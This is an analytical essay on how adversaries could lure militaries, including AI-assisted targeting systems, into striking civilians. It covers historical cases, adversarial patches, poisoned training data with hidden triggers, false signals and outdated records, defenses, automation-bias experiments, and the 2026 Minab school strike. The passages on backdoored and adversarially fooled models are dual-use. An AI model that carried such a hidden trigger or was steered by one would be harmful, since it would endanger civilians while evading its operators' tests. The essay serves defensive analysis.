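Some support comes from outside the military. For *ISIS has found a new, deadly use for human shields in Mosul* (2017), The World interviewed a journalist with a network of informants in the city. He said that before 17 March he had heard several reports that Islamic State was confining people in buildings and then shooting at aircraft to provoke a strike. The timing matters because the coalition did not yet need an excuse for Jadidah. But he gave his account only afterwards, and his informants were anonymous. That April the Pentagon released a video that it said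 showed the tactic, and officials cited at least three recent examples, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon says this video shows ISIS using sinister new tactics* (2017).

*Civilians complicate final phase of Mosul fight*, in the Oman Observer, describes one failed attempt to bait an airstrike, as told by an American officer, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning. Militants fired from the windows of a house and then planned to slip through a hole in the wall into the next building, leaving the aircraft overhead to bomb whoever was left behind. Browning said that his side "automatically knew" what they were doing, and nobody called a strike. His account is more believable because he had no deaths to explain away, though armies also benefit from being seen to spare civilians. Fighters in cities often move through walls for their own safety, so the militants may not have meant to bait a strike.

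Baiting cannot account for all the civilian deaths in the battle. Human Rights Watch (2017) documented seven other attacks by Iraqi or coalition forces in west Mosul that killed at least 44 civilians. It concluded that those forces had probably taken too few precautions.

### Fire redirected for another purpose

In the two cases from 1944, the deceivers put civilians at risk without wanting them dead. Britain sent Germany false reports about where German V-1 flying bombs were landing, so that the Germans would adjust their aim in the wrong direction. As a historical example of the agnostic false positive, Kwik cites false British reports that led Germany to bomb civilian neighborhoods. He writes that the British presumably did not want English homes destroyed.

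The deception depended on the Germans being able to check little for themselves. If it worked, it benefited Britain as a whole but endangered the people living under the bombs' new path. Its effect is harder to establish than the fact that it took place, because the V-1 was so inaccurate that many bombs would have gone astray anyway.

On D-Day, the Allies dropped dummy parachutists to keep German soldiers away from the beaches by sending them to look for an airborne landing that had not taken place. The planners could have foreseen that troops hunting for paratroopers in a village would endanger the people who lived there. Corn does not claim that any civilian died as a result.

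### Why the record misleads

The only two established deceptions are ones their planners could be proud of, probably because a party that set out to get civilians killed has every reason to keep quiet. Proof of such a plan would have to come from a defector, captured documents or traces at the site.

The striking force has its own reasons to misrepresent what happened, depending on who deceived it. If the enemy arranged the deaths, much of the blame moves to the enemy. American officials claimed within a week that this had happened at Granai. Their spokeswoman was still making the claim a month later, Inter Press Service reports, shortly before the inquiry failed to confirm it. But if the force's own informant lied, the force looks gullible and has to admit that it hit the wrong people. After the Paktia and Azizabad strikes, US commanders defended the intelligence and the target. The record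 therefore probably overstates lures by enemies and understates those by allies and informants.

A force's claim that it was lured into killing civilians is weak evidence if it often makes that claim when no lure was involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of strikes that kill civilians result from a lure, and that the striking force claims a lure in 90 percent of those cases and in 30 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 strikes, it would make the claim correctly 45 times and wrongly 285 times, so only about 14 percent of its claims would be true. After Granai, Human Rights Watch urged the United States to end this sort of habit and stop blaming human shields when the charge was "untrue or unproven".

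Successful lures may also go unnoticed. Investigators suspected planted explosives in Mosul partly because the damage was too great for one bomb. Without the explosives, a strike on snipers at a house with families hidden inside might have looked like an ordinary case of civilians dying beside fighters. In Marib, few people would have asked who supplied the tip if the victim had been a farmer. He was a deputy governor whose powerful tribe demanded answers, and even so the American suspicions did not become public until more than a year later.

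Cases in which a force recognizes the bait and holds its fire are also missing from the record, because nobody dies and there is usually nothing to report. Browning's story is known only because he told it to a journalist. All five modern cases concern US or US-led forces, which at least sometimes publish summaries of their inquiries and answer to a legislature that can demand documents. Armies that publish nothing may have fallen for lures just as often.

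## How a machine can be led to mark a civilian site as a target

In the older cases, a false tip or a sniper on a roof only had to convince people, but with automated targeting the deceiver has to fool software first. Legal and policy writers describe four ways to do this: making something look like a target, tampering with training data, producing misleading signals or behavior, and using false or outdated records.

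| Route | Access the deceiver needs | Control over what the machine marks | Would a person notice the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading appearance | None, though knowing the software helps | High in the laboratory, low outdoors | Usually, on seeing the object |
| Poisoned data, no trigger | Some influence over training data | Low | Perhaps, as errors mount |
| Poisoned data, hidden trigger | The same, plus a way to show the trigger | High in experiments | Not in ordinary testing |
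| Misleading signals or behavior | None, but some idea of what the enemy monitors | Moderate | Often not |
| False or outdated records | A source the enemy trusts, or none if the record is merely old | High if false, low if merely old | Only by checking other sources |

These ratings are rough, because most of the experiments behind them used civilian software and studied how to hide things from it.

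### Misleading appearance

Kwik's turtle story comes from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier label it a rifle. They photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognized a turtle in 2. They also printed a baseball meant to pass for an espresso. The classifier labeled it an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 31 and recognized a baseball in 10. It had recognized ordinary copies of both objects every time.

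The team picked "rifle" at random rather than choosing a label that was especially easy to produce. But the rest of the test favored them. They attacked a standard public classifier that they could inspect in full, and it only had to give each photograph one label. A weapon's software first has to find objects in a busy scene, often from far away. The experiment did not involve a weapon, military software or a person carrying the turtle.

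People may notice a machine's mistake even if they miss the trick that caused it. Kwik cites a 2019 demonstration in which the Chinese company Tencent hid a pattern in the picture on a roadside screen, and passing Tesla cars turned on their windshield wipers. A driver could not have seen the pattern but could have seen that it wasn't raining.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning happens before the system reaches the battlefield. Kwik compares it to an enemy secretly adding a line to a squad's training program that tells the soldiers to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. The squad performs normally until it enters such a room.

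The deceiver may need less influence over the training data than one would expect. Kwik notes that developers collect data from the internet and pay outsiders to label it, and that even the Pentagon has used gig workers in developing drones. Crude tampering makes a model worse in general, so the deceiver has little control over which building the model gets wrong, and the rise in errors may alert the force using it.

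A hidden trigger gives the deceiver much more control, since the model works normally until a cue the deceiver has chosen appears. In one experiment that Kwik describes, researchers made a number-reading program answer "8" to any number by adding a tiny mark to the image. Ordinary tests would miss this fault because they would not contain the trigger. Testing for every possible trigger is intractable, according to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force.

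The harder part for the deceiver would probably be getting the data into the right model. The deceiver might have to do this years before the attack, without knowing whether the developers would keep the tampered examples or replace the model before then.

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an article calling for better tests of targeting software, concedes that someone might poison training data to provoke public condemnation, but gives no example.

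### Misleading signals and behavior

Targeting systems also take in radio and radar signals, which a deceiver can send without any access to the system. In a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether deceptions designed for AI would work against American military systems. In one test, they altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that it sounded the same but software transcribed it as "continue forward". The method required full knowledge of the software and did not work reliably over the air. When the team sent voice clips by radio, static prevented the software from transcribing them, whether or not they had been altered.

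A deceiver needs no knowledge of the software to send a plainly false message, as in Corn's hypothetical about invented forces. An analyst who listened to the message would receive the same false information as the machine. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest, without testing it, that false radar signals might fool people as well as AI because they exploit the way radar works. A signal can also suggest a location, although the deceiver cannot be sure that the enemy will pick it up or connect it with a particular building.

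Behavior can mislead a machine in the same way. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he had loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after their family had also loaded water jugs. Just Security suggests that software trained to look for car bombs may have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected. Nobody has suggested that either case involved deliberate deception.

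In Kabul, the US military mistook the jugs for explosives. A person would recognize a turtle figurine as a toy, but may make the same mistake as the machine when watching someone load containers into a car. To exploit this, a deceiver would have to know which behavior the enemy found suspicious and get civilians to behave that way at the right moment.

### False and outdated records

A false record gives the deceiver the most control because it can name an address. The deceiver needs a source that the enemy trusts, such as an informant or a public database that the enemy collects. Nothing at the site has to change, so a reviewer who looks at the building sees nothing odd. To catch the false record, the reviewer needs a second source that is independent of the first.

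An outdated record can have the same effect without anyone lying. According to Völkerrechtsblog, US forces reportedly mistook the school in Minab for a military base because of old data. A deceiver could exploit such a record only if it knew what the enemy's files contained. Otherwise, it cannot control which old entries survive or when the enemy acts on them.

### Any error and a chosen error

Kwik's point that forcing a specific error is harder than forcing just any error matters most for the first two routes. A classifier can give many wrong answers, but usually only one or two of them help the deceiver. The MIT results show the difference even though the researchers had full access to the software. The software misclassified the turtle in 98 photographs but made the chosen error in 82. For the baseball, the figures were 90 and 59.

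An error chosen by the attacker can be much rarer than that. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, studied patterns that deceive the software used to recognize goods in shops without staff. In one test, each pattern was meant to make the software mistake an item for a particular snack, and the patterns succeeded only about a quarter of the time on average. A lure needs an equally specific error, such as detecting a rocket launcher in an empty schoolyard or mistaking a clinic for a command post.

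The deceiver also needs the error to occur at a chosen place and time. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of civilian buildings. In a city with 10,000 of them, it flags 10 without any deception. But the chance that it flags one particular building is 1 in 1,000. If families are in that building for four hours a day and a strike could come at any hour, the chance that the detector flags it and a strike hits while they are inside is at most 1 in 6,000.

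Making the detector less accurate in general hardly helps the deceiver. If it made ten times as many errors, it would flag 100 of the 10,000 buildings, and the chosen building would still have only a 1 in 100 chance of being among them. To raise that chance to one half, the deceiver would have to make the detector flag 5,000 buildings, and the striking force would switch it off long before then. So the lure has to work on the chosen building without affecting the rest.

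If the striking force acts on one of the 10 ordinary errors, its enemy can publicize the civilian deaths without having planted anything. If there was a lure, investigators would have to pick out the one deliberate error among 11 that look much the same.

### Results outdoors and across several sensors

In RAND's outdoor test, printed patterns meant to hide a Jeep from automated detectors were less reliable than in the digital version. Zhang and colleagues, who had full knowledge of the three detectors they were attacking, filmed the Jeep from a drone as it drove through a remote site with and without the patterns. Digitally, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, their effect depended heavily on the drone's height and disappeared once the Jeep looked small. The team estimated that at real surveillance distances a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field,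 which rules it out for anything that moves. Buildings don't move, but a person checking the image would almost certainly notice a pattern that big.

More recent tests have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the arrangement that hid cars best in simulation did not work best outdoors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's score under attack rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance increased to only nine meters. But in *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial detectors, a printed pattern worked nearly as well as its digital version and cut an unprotected detector's confidence to 0.01.

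Commercial products may be harder to fool than laboratory models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks, including ones that create false signs, on systems sold in cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier academic work suggested.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But an extra sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded driving data to simulate attacks on five systems that combine a camera with radar, disturbing one sensor at a time. Disturbing the radar usually had little effect, but even moderate disturbance of the camera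 seriously degraded performance because the systems relied on it so heavily.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues counted any loss of performance as a success for the attacker, whereas a lure would have to produce the same false target on every sensor or make the system ignore any sensor that didn't show it. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) describes an artillery shell that finds its own targets and attacks only if at least two of three independent measurements fit. That rule would probably defeat the turtle, but it wouldn't prevent a strike if a false record had sent the shell to the wrong place and the vehicles there resembled military ones.

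### How much the skeptics' evidence covers

RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases. They require too much knowledge of the enemy's software, and ordinary methods are often cheaper and work better. The study is good evidence against the more alarming claims about adversarial inputs, but only indirect evidence about lures, because it expressly left false positives to future work. Other work has studied false positives, including *APRICOT* (2019), a public collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns made to trigger false detections in real scenes. None of this work shows how often such a pattern would deceive a military system.

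If Kwik is right, luring should be harder than hiding, which would strengthen RAND's conclusion, but one of RAND's own calculations suggests otherwise. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern hid a vehicle from the software 99 percent of the time, the software would still recognize it in video about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. By the same arithmetic, a false target that appeared in only 1 percent of frames would also be detected about every 3.3 seconds. Whether the system would then nominate the false target would depend on how many sightings it required.

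The skeptics' case is weakest against false signals and wrong records, which require no knowledge of machine learning. RAND's remark that ordinary methods often work better supports this point. But these methods also make AI less central to the scheme, since informants were accused of misdirecting American strikes long before Maven. AI would still matter if, as Opinio Juris argues, it carries faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and scale, with fewer opportunities to verify it. This seems a more realistic worry than the turtle example, at least for systems that produce target lists.

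### Defenses before a person sees the target

Developers can train a detector to resist known deceptions. In *ARMOR*, a detector under attack kept a confidence of 0.75 after special training and 0.38 after ordinary additional training. In a RAND simulation, adding clutter to radar images cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 percent, and retraining on such images raised it to 56 percent.

Retraining works after someone has recognized the deception. Zhang and colleagues say that the time needed to recognize it varies widely and depends partly on luck, and that developing a fix then takes days or weeks. That delay may be acceptable against an enemy who hides tanks every day, but a lure may only have to work once, so the fix could come too late.

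Testing has a similar gap. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess military AI. The National Academies suggest making poisoning difficult and monitoring deployed systems for drops in performance. Monitoring should catch crude poisoning, but a model with a hidden trigger might make one disastrous mistake with little change in its average accuracy.

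Another defense is to limit where armies use the system. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. In the earlier example, using the detector in an area with 100 civilian buildings instead of 10,000 would cut the expected false flags from 10 to 0.1. A deceiver would also have fewer people to put at risk. But an enemy could escape the weapon by moving into a town, and armies that fight in cities want help there most. Such a limit would also not cover decision-support systems, which may search a whole country for targets.

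Developers could also train software to recognize the red cross, the red crescent and other protective signs. Just Security reports that the US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers, and proposes a test that a system would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem was present. Such a rule could stop an attempt to lure a strike onto a marked hospital, regardless of the other data. It would not protect homes, markets or most schools, since they do not carry these emblems.

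A weapon that relies on heat or radar may not detect a painted cross, and the cross may be too small for a camera to make out. Hinck and colleagues therefore propose an emblem that several kinds of sensor could detect, and suggest that software might give a signal from a protected site priority over all others. The stronger that priority, the more an army would gain by putting a false emblem on an ammunition store. Such abuse could later endanger civilians if commanders who had been fooled set their software to ignore the emblem and it then marked a real hospital as a target.

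Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and authentication as ways to prevent such misuse. Both sides in a war would then have to trust whoever issued the credentials, and a clinic that had lost its transmitter or never received one would still need protection.

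## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

If a false target gets past the software's defenses, a human reviewer may still reject it before the strike. The reviewer can notice that something is wrong if they have evidence the deceiver has not influenced, but they have little reason to object if they see only the deceiver's cue, passed on by the software.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine nominates a lured site with probability 0.2. If the cue works only on software, like the pattern on the turtles, the reviewer might approve 10 percent of these errors, and the chance of a strike is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the cue also misleads the reviewer, who then approves 80 percent, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose a source that the deceiver has not touched is then checked, and it passes only one in five of the false targets the reviewer approved. The chance falls to 0.16 ×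 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent. The deceiver's break-even chance in the earlier calculation was just under 7 percent, so the independent source would be enough to make this lure not worth attempting.

The source has to actually be independent. If it repeats the false record that misled the machine, a check against it might pass nine in ten of the false targets instead of one in five. The chance of a strike would then be 0.144, and the reviewer would be more confident without good reason. Before the Azizabad raid in 2008, several people checked parts of the informants' story, but only the informants supported the most important claim, that the Taliban commander was in the village that night.

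### When the mistake is visible

The case for keeping a person in the decision is strongest for cues that fool only machines. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, discuss the turtle experiment and another in which software mistook slightly altered pictures of school buses for ostriches. They argue that a human operator would never make that mistake, because the small changes that mislead the software do not affect what a person sees. Developers cannot simply patch the weakness, because it comes from the way these systems learn. Amoroso and his colleagues therefore want people to remain a "fail-safe" in decisions to use force.

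This argument is convincing for the turtles. It also applies to models poisoned with a hidden trigger, since a reviewer who can see that a building is a clinic does not need to know why the software classified it as a command post.

But the reviewer has to see the building, and people who work with a decision-support system may see only a marker on a map, a score and a short explanation. Amoroso and colleagues accept that an attacker could corrupt these too. They describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a photograph of a truck. The software still recognized the truck, but its explanation attributed the result entirely to the cloudy sky in the background. A reviewer would probably find that explanation strange. A false but plausible explanation would be a worse problem, though the experiment did not produce one.

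The software may also have narrowed the choice before the reviewer sees anything. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts what it calls the triage trap with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the system filters out competing hypotheses and shows only a single "best" target. The commander could study that target carefully and never learn that some of the data pointed to a school.

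Old records cause a similar problem. A reviewer who checks a nomination against the database it came from will find that the two match, even if the entry is years out of date, as it reportedly was at Minab.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

Several experiments have measured how readily people follow a machine's wrong advice about threats or targets. None involved an adversary who arranged the evidence to mislead both the machine and the person. In most, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, which is closer to ordinary error than to a lure.

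The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

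They did so in 23 percent of those rounds. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent and those with the strongest background 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count changes to right and wrong answers alike, so they measure how much people relied on the advice and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

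Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) dealt with this problem in a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and comparing them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. They measured automation bias only when the AI's advice was wrong, and only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

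Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. One reason for caution is that the cadets were much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

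The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is generally sensible, but it could hurt a reviewer facing a lure, because a lure produces a rare failure in a system that has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Alpha's sentry guns had never mistaken a villager for a soldier, so a person overseeing them would have had good reason to be less vigilant.

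Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of bias because a hidden feature made it impossible to check the answer. Reviewers face much the same problem when a deceiver has shaped their evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this situation. Participants saw eight photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as showing enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer and then decided whether to fire a missile.

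In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, with 423 people, they changed it 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which would help protect civilians endangered by a lure.

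These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting. The result may reflect poor memory as much as trust in machines. Still, with only their memory to consult, participants gave way about 60 to 70 percent of the time. Kahn's participants could check the advice against the aircraft and a guide. Cadets in that study followed wrong advice 8 percent of the time, and civilians 18 percent. These results loosely resemble the invented approval rates of 80 and 10 percent in the example above, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

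In all three studies, people gave their own answer before hearing the machine's, whereas a person reviewing a machine's nomination sees the machine's answer first. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment closer to that order, in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from several people. Half of them worked unaided, and practically none chose the person labeled C. The researchers told the other half that an AI had identified C, and 35 percent of them chose C, more than chose anyone else. When asked why, they wrote that they had trusted the AI.

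This experiment looks more like a lure than the others do, because the researchers deliberately had the machine accuse C, whom people would not have suspected. But they did nothing to make C look guilty. A lure that also shaped the evidence could do better than 35 percent, although trained reviewers might be harder to fool than these participants.

The main evidence against automation bias comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested soldiers on a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human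 intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no sign of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against drawing too much from one study.

This seriously challenges the idea that soldiers simply approve whatever the machine proposes. But the study measured willingness to approve strikes, not the ability to spot a false target. A reviewer who distrusts all machine nominations will reject some lures along with many genuine targets. Extra detail helps against a lure only if it comes from a source the deceiver has not influenced. Otherwise, it may make a false nomination more persuasive.

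### How long reviewers take

The best-known account of review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly uses behavior, social contacts and other data to rate how likely a person is to be a militant. In 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. According to the summary of their findings in CIGI's *AI at War*, officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, although the system was reportedly wrong about 10 percent of the time.

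If both figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, and one officer could have approved everyone in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At ten minutes per person, it would have taken about three years.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence sources and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, also think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required before a strike. The original account relied on anonymous officers, and outsiders cannot inspect the records that might settle the matter.

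Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, a longer review would not necessarily have caught the errors. A file on someone's contacts and movements contains nothing as obvious as a toy turtle in a villager's hand. Even with ten minutes, an officer would have needed other evidence to check the file against, such as a recent report from a different source.

Having more targets also leaves less time to review each one. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. One team reviewing targets one at a time could spend about two and a half working days on each of the human team's targets, but less than ten minutes on each of the AI system's. Armies may also assign fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003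 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Needing fewer people may be worthwhile, but it leaves fewer who might know that a building is a school.

Crews working under great time pressure have erred both by trusting machines and by overruling them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

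### How people misidentify targets without AI

People also make such mistakes when no software has nominated the target. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. It discusses forces, such as the international coalitions in Afghanistan and against Islamic State, that conducted legal and policy reviews for every strike. In some cases commanders had decided that the military gain justified the harm, but the vast majority of cases resulted from human error.

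Decision-makers made two main kinds of error. They missed signs that civilians were present, or they mistook civilians for combatants, often because they had linked intelligence to the wrong person or place or had read hostile intent into ordinary behavior. False records and misleading behavior would exploit the same two weaknesses, so human review does not provide the independent check on these lures that it provides on the turtle.

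Devitt and colleagues also examine strikes on hospitals, including the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and several by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations, displayed a red crescent, and were on the lists of places that pilots must not attack. These strikes mostly occurred in fast-moving, unplanned operations. The attack in Afghanistan, for example, was meant to defend troops on the ground. Correct information was available from an independent source, but it did not reach the people deciding or they did not use it.

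An analysis of this kind shows that the mistakes a lure would depend on are common, and that forces with lawyers and formal checks make them. It cannot show how well review works overall, because it leaves out every strike that a reviewer stopped.

### What makes review stronger

The most direct improvement is to give reviewers a source that does not share the machine's data. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations are less reliable, and Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

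The source a reviewer needs depends on the lure. If the lure is a cue that only software can see, an ordinary photograph may be enough to expose it. If it is a false record that calls an apartment block a headquarters, a photograph of the roof will not help, but a day of watching might, if it shows children coming and going. If it is a false message, the reviewer needs to know where it came from and whether a second report just repeats it. Devitt and colleagues argue that evidence is worth more when its sources are both independent and diverse. One sensor and a phone call to an aid agency that works in the town are more help than three sensors on one drone.

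They also propose a shared communications network through which aid groups, armies and others could report protected sites and leave a record that nobody could later dispute. This would give reviewers current information from outside the military. But somebody would have to verify the entries, and the paper notes that relief organizations treat messages from bystanders in a disaster as unverifiable. The hospital strikes suggest that such a network would help little unless the people approving urgent strikes consulted it.

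Imagery has to be recent as well as independent, because pictures from last year cannot show who moved in last week. Before the Mosul strike, waiting for the weather to clear might have revealed the families in the house, although people hiding indoors are hard to see from the air in any weather.

Armies can also change when reviewers see the AI's recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see it, or showing it only on request. These measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A targeting team could have one analyst describe what is at a site before learning why the software flagged it. However, people in Holbrook's own experiments still deferred to the AI after giving their own answers first, so this probably works best when the analyst can re-examine the evidence.

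Training may also help. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could reduce the risk of automation bias. It could teach reviewers how a system fails and when to doubt it, but it cannot tell them whether a particular nomination is false.

All these measures take time, and most of the delays will prove unnecessary. Suppose reviewers have approved 100 targets, 4 of which are lures, and a check against an independent source stops 80 percent of the lures but also raises doubts about 10 percent of the genuine targets. The check would hold up about 13 targets, roughly 3 lures and 10 genuine ones. A commander under pressure to strike quickly would find this mostly a nuisance. War on the Rocks argues that institutions that value speed and apparent certainty above deliberation come to treat human judgment as friction.

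Reviewers need the authority to delay a strike without proving that the target is false, because they need the time to find out. Troops under fire may not be able to wait. But if planners chose a building several days earlier, watching it for another day will often do much less harm than a mistaken strike.

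## The Minab school strike of February 2026

As far as the public record shows, the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was a mistake and not the result of a lure. It is still relevant to lures because officials and journalists have described in unusual detail how a school full of children passed through AI-assisted targeting and human approval, the same process a lured target would have to pass through.

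Much of the detail comes from unnamed officials, and some news outlets only summarize what others reported. Counts of the dead differ. In March, Iranian officials put the number at 175 or more, according to The New York Times (2026). The Minab prosecutor counted 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

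### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence was built between the building and the rest of the base, which the Guard continued to use. The New York Times found from satellite images that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, that it had three new public entrances and a painted sports field, and that its walls were now blue and pink. Military Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

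The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" still labeled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used this outdated data to create the strike coordinates.

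Accounts differ on what the Americans thought the building was. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cites one source who said it was listed as a factory and another who mentioned an arms depot in the same area. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would matter here, because a claim that a particular person is present is much easier to plant than a ten-year-old database entry. But the American officials quoted in the press describe an old record, and the mission did not suggest that anyone had planted the intelligence.

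The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, using a tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If so, American intelligence had a record for about seven years that should have kept the building off the target list.

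The Pentagon keeps a list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites that its forces must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. He said the office stopped updating it after Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut its staff.

### The last checks before the strike

A former senior defense official told Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, that specialists choose such targets years in advance under several layers of oversight, but may not look at them again until someone considers a strike. Planners can then use Palantir's Maven Smart System to draw up lists of targets from the database, sorted, for example, by distance or by the chance of destroying the target. The list for the opening phase of the war contained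 thousands of potential targets.

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets and repeatedly prompted users to re-verify the intelligence. If this is right, automation bias can't explain the whole failure, because people overrode automated warnings.

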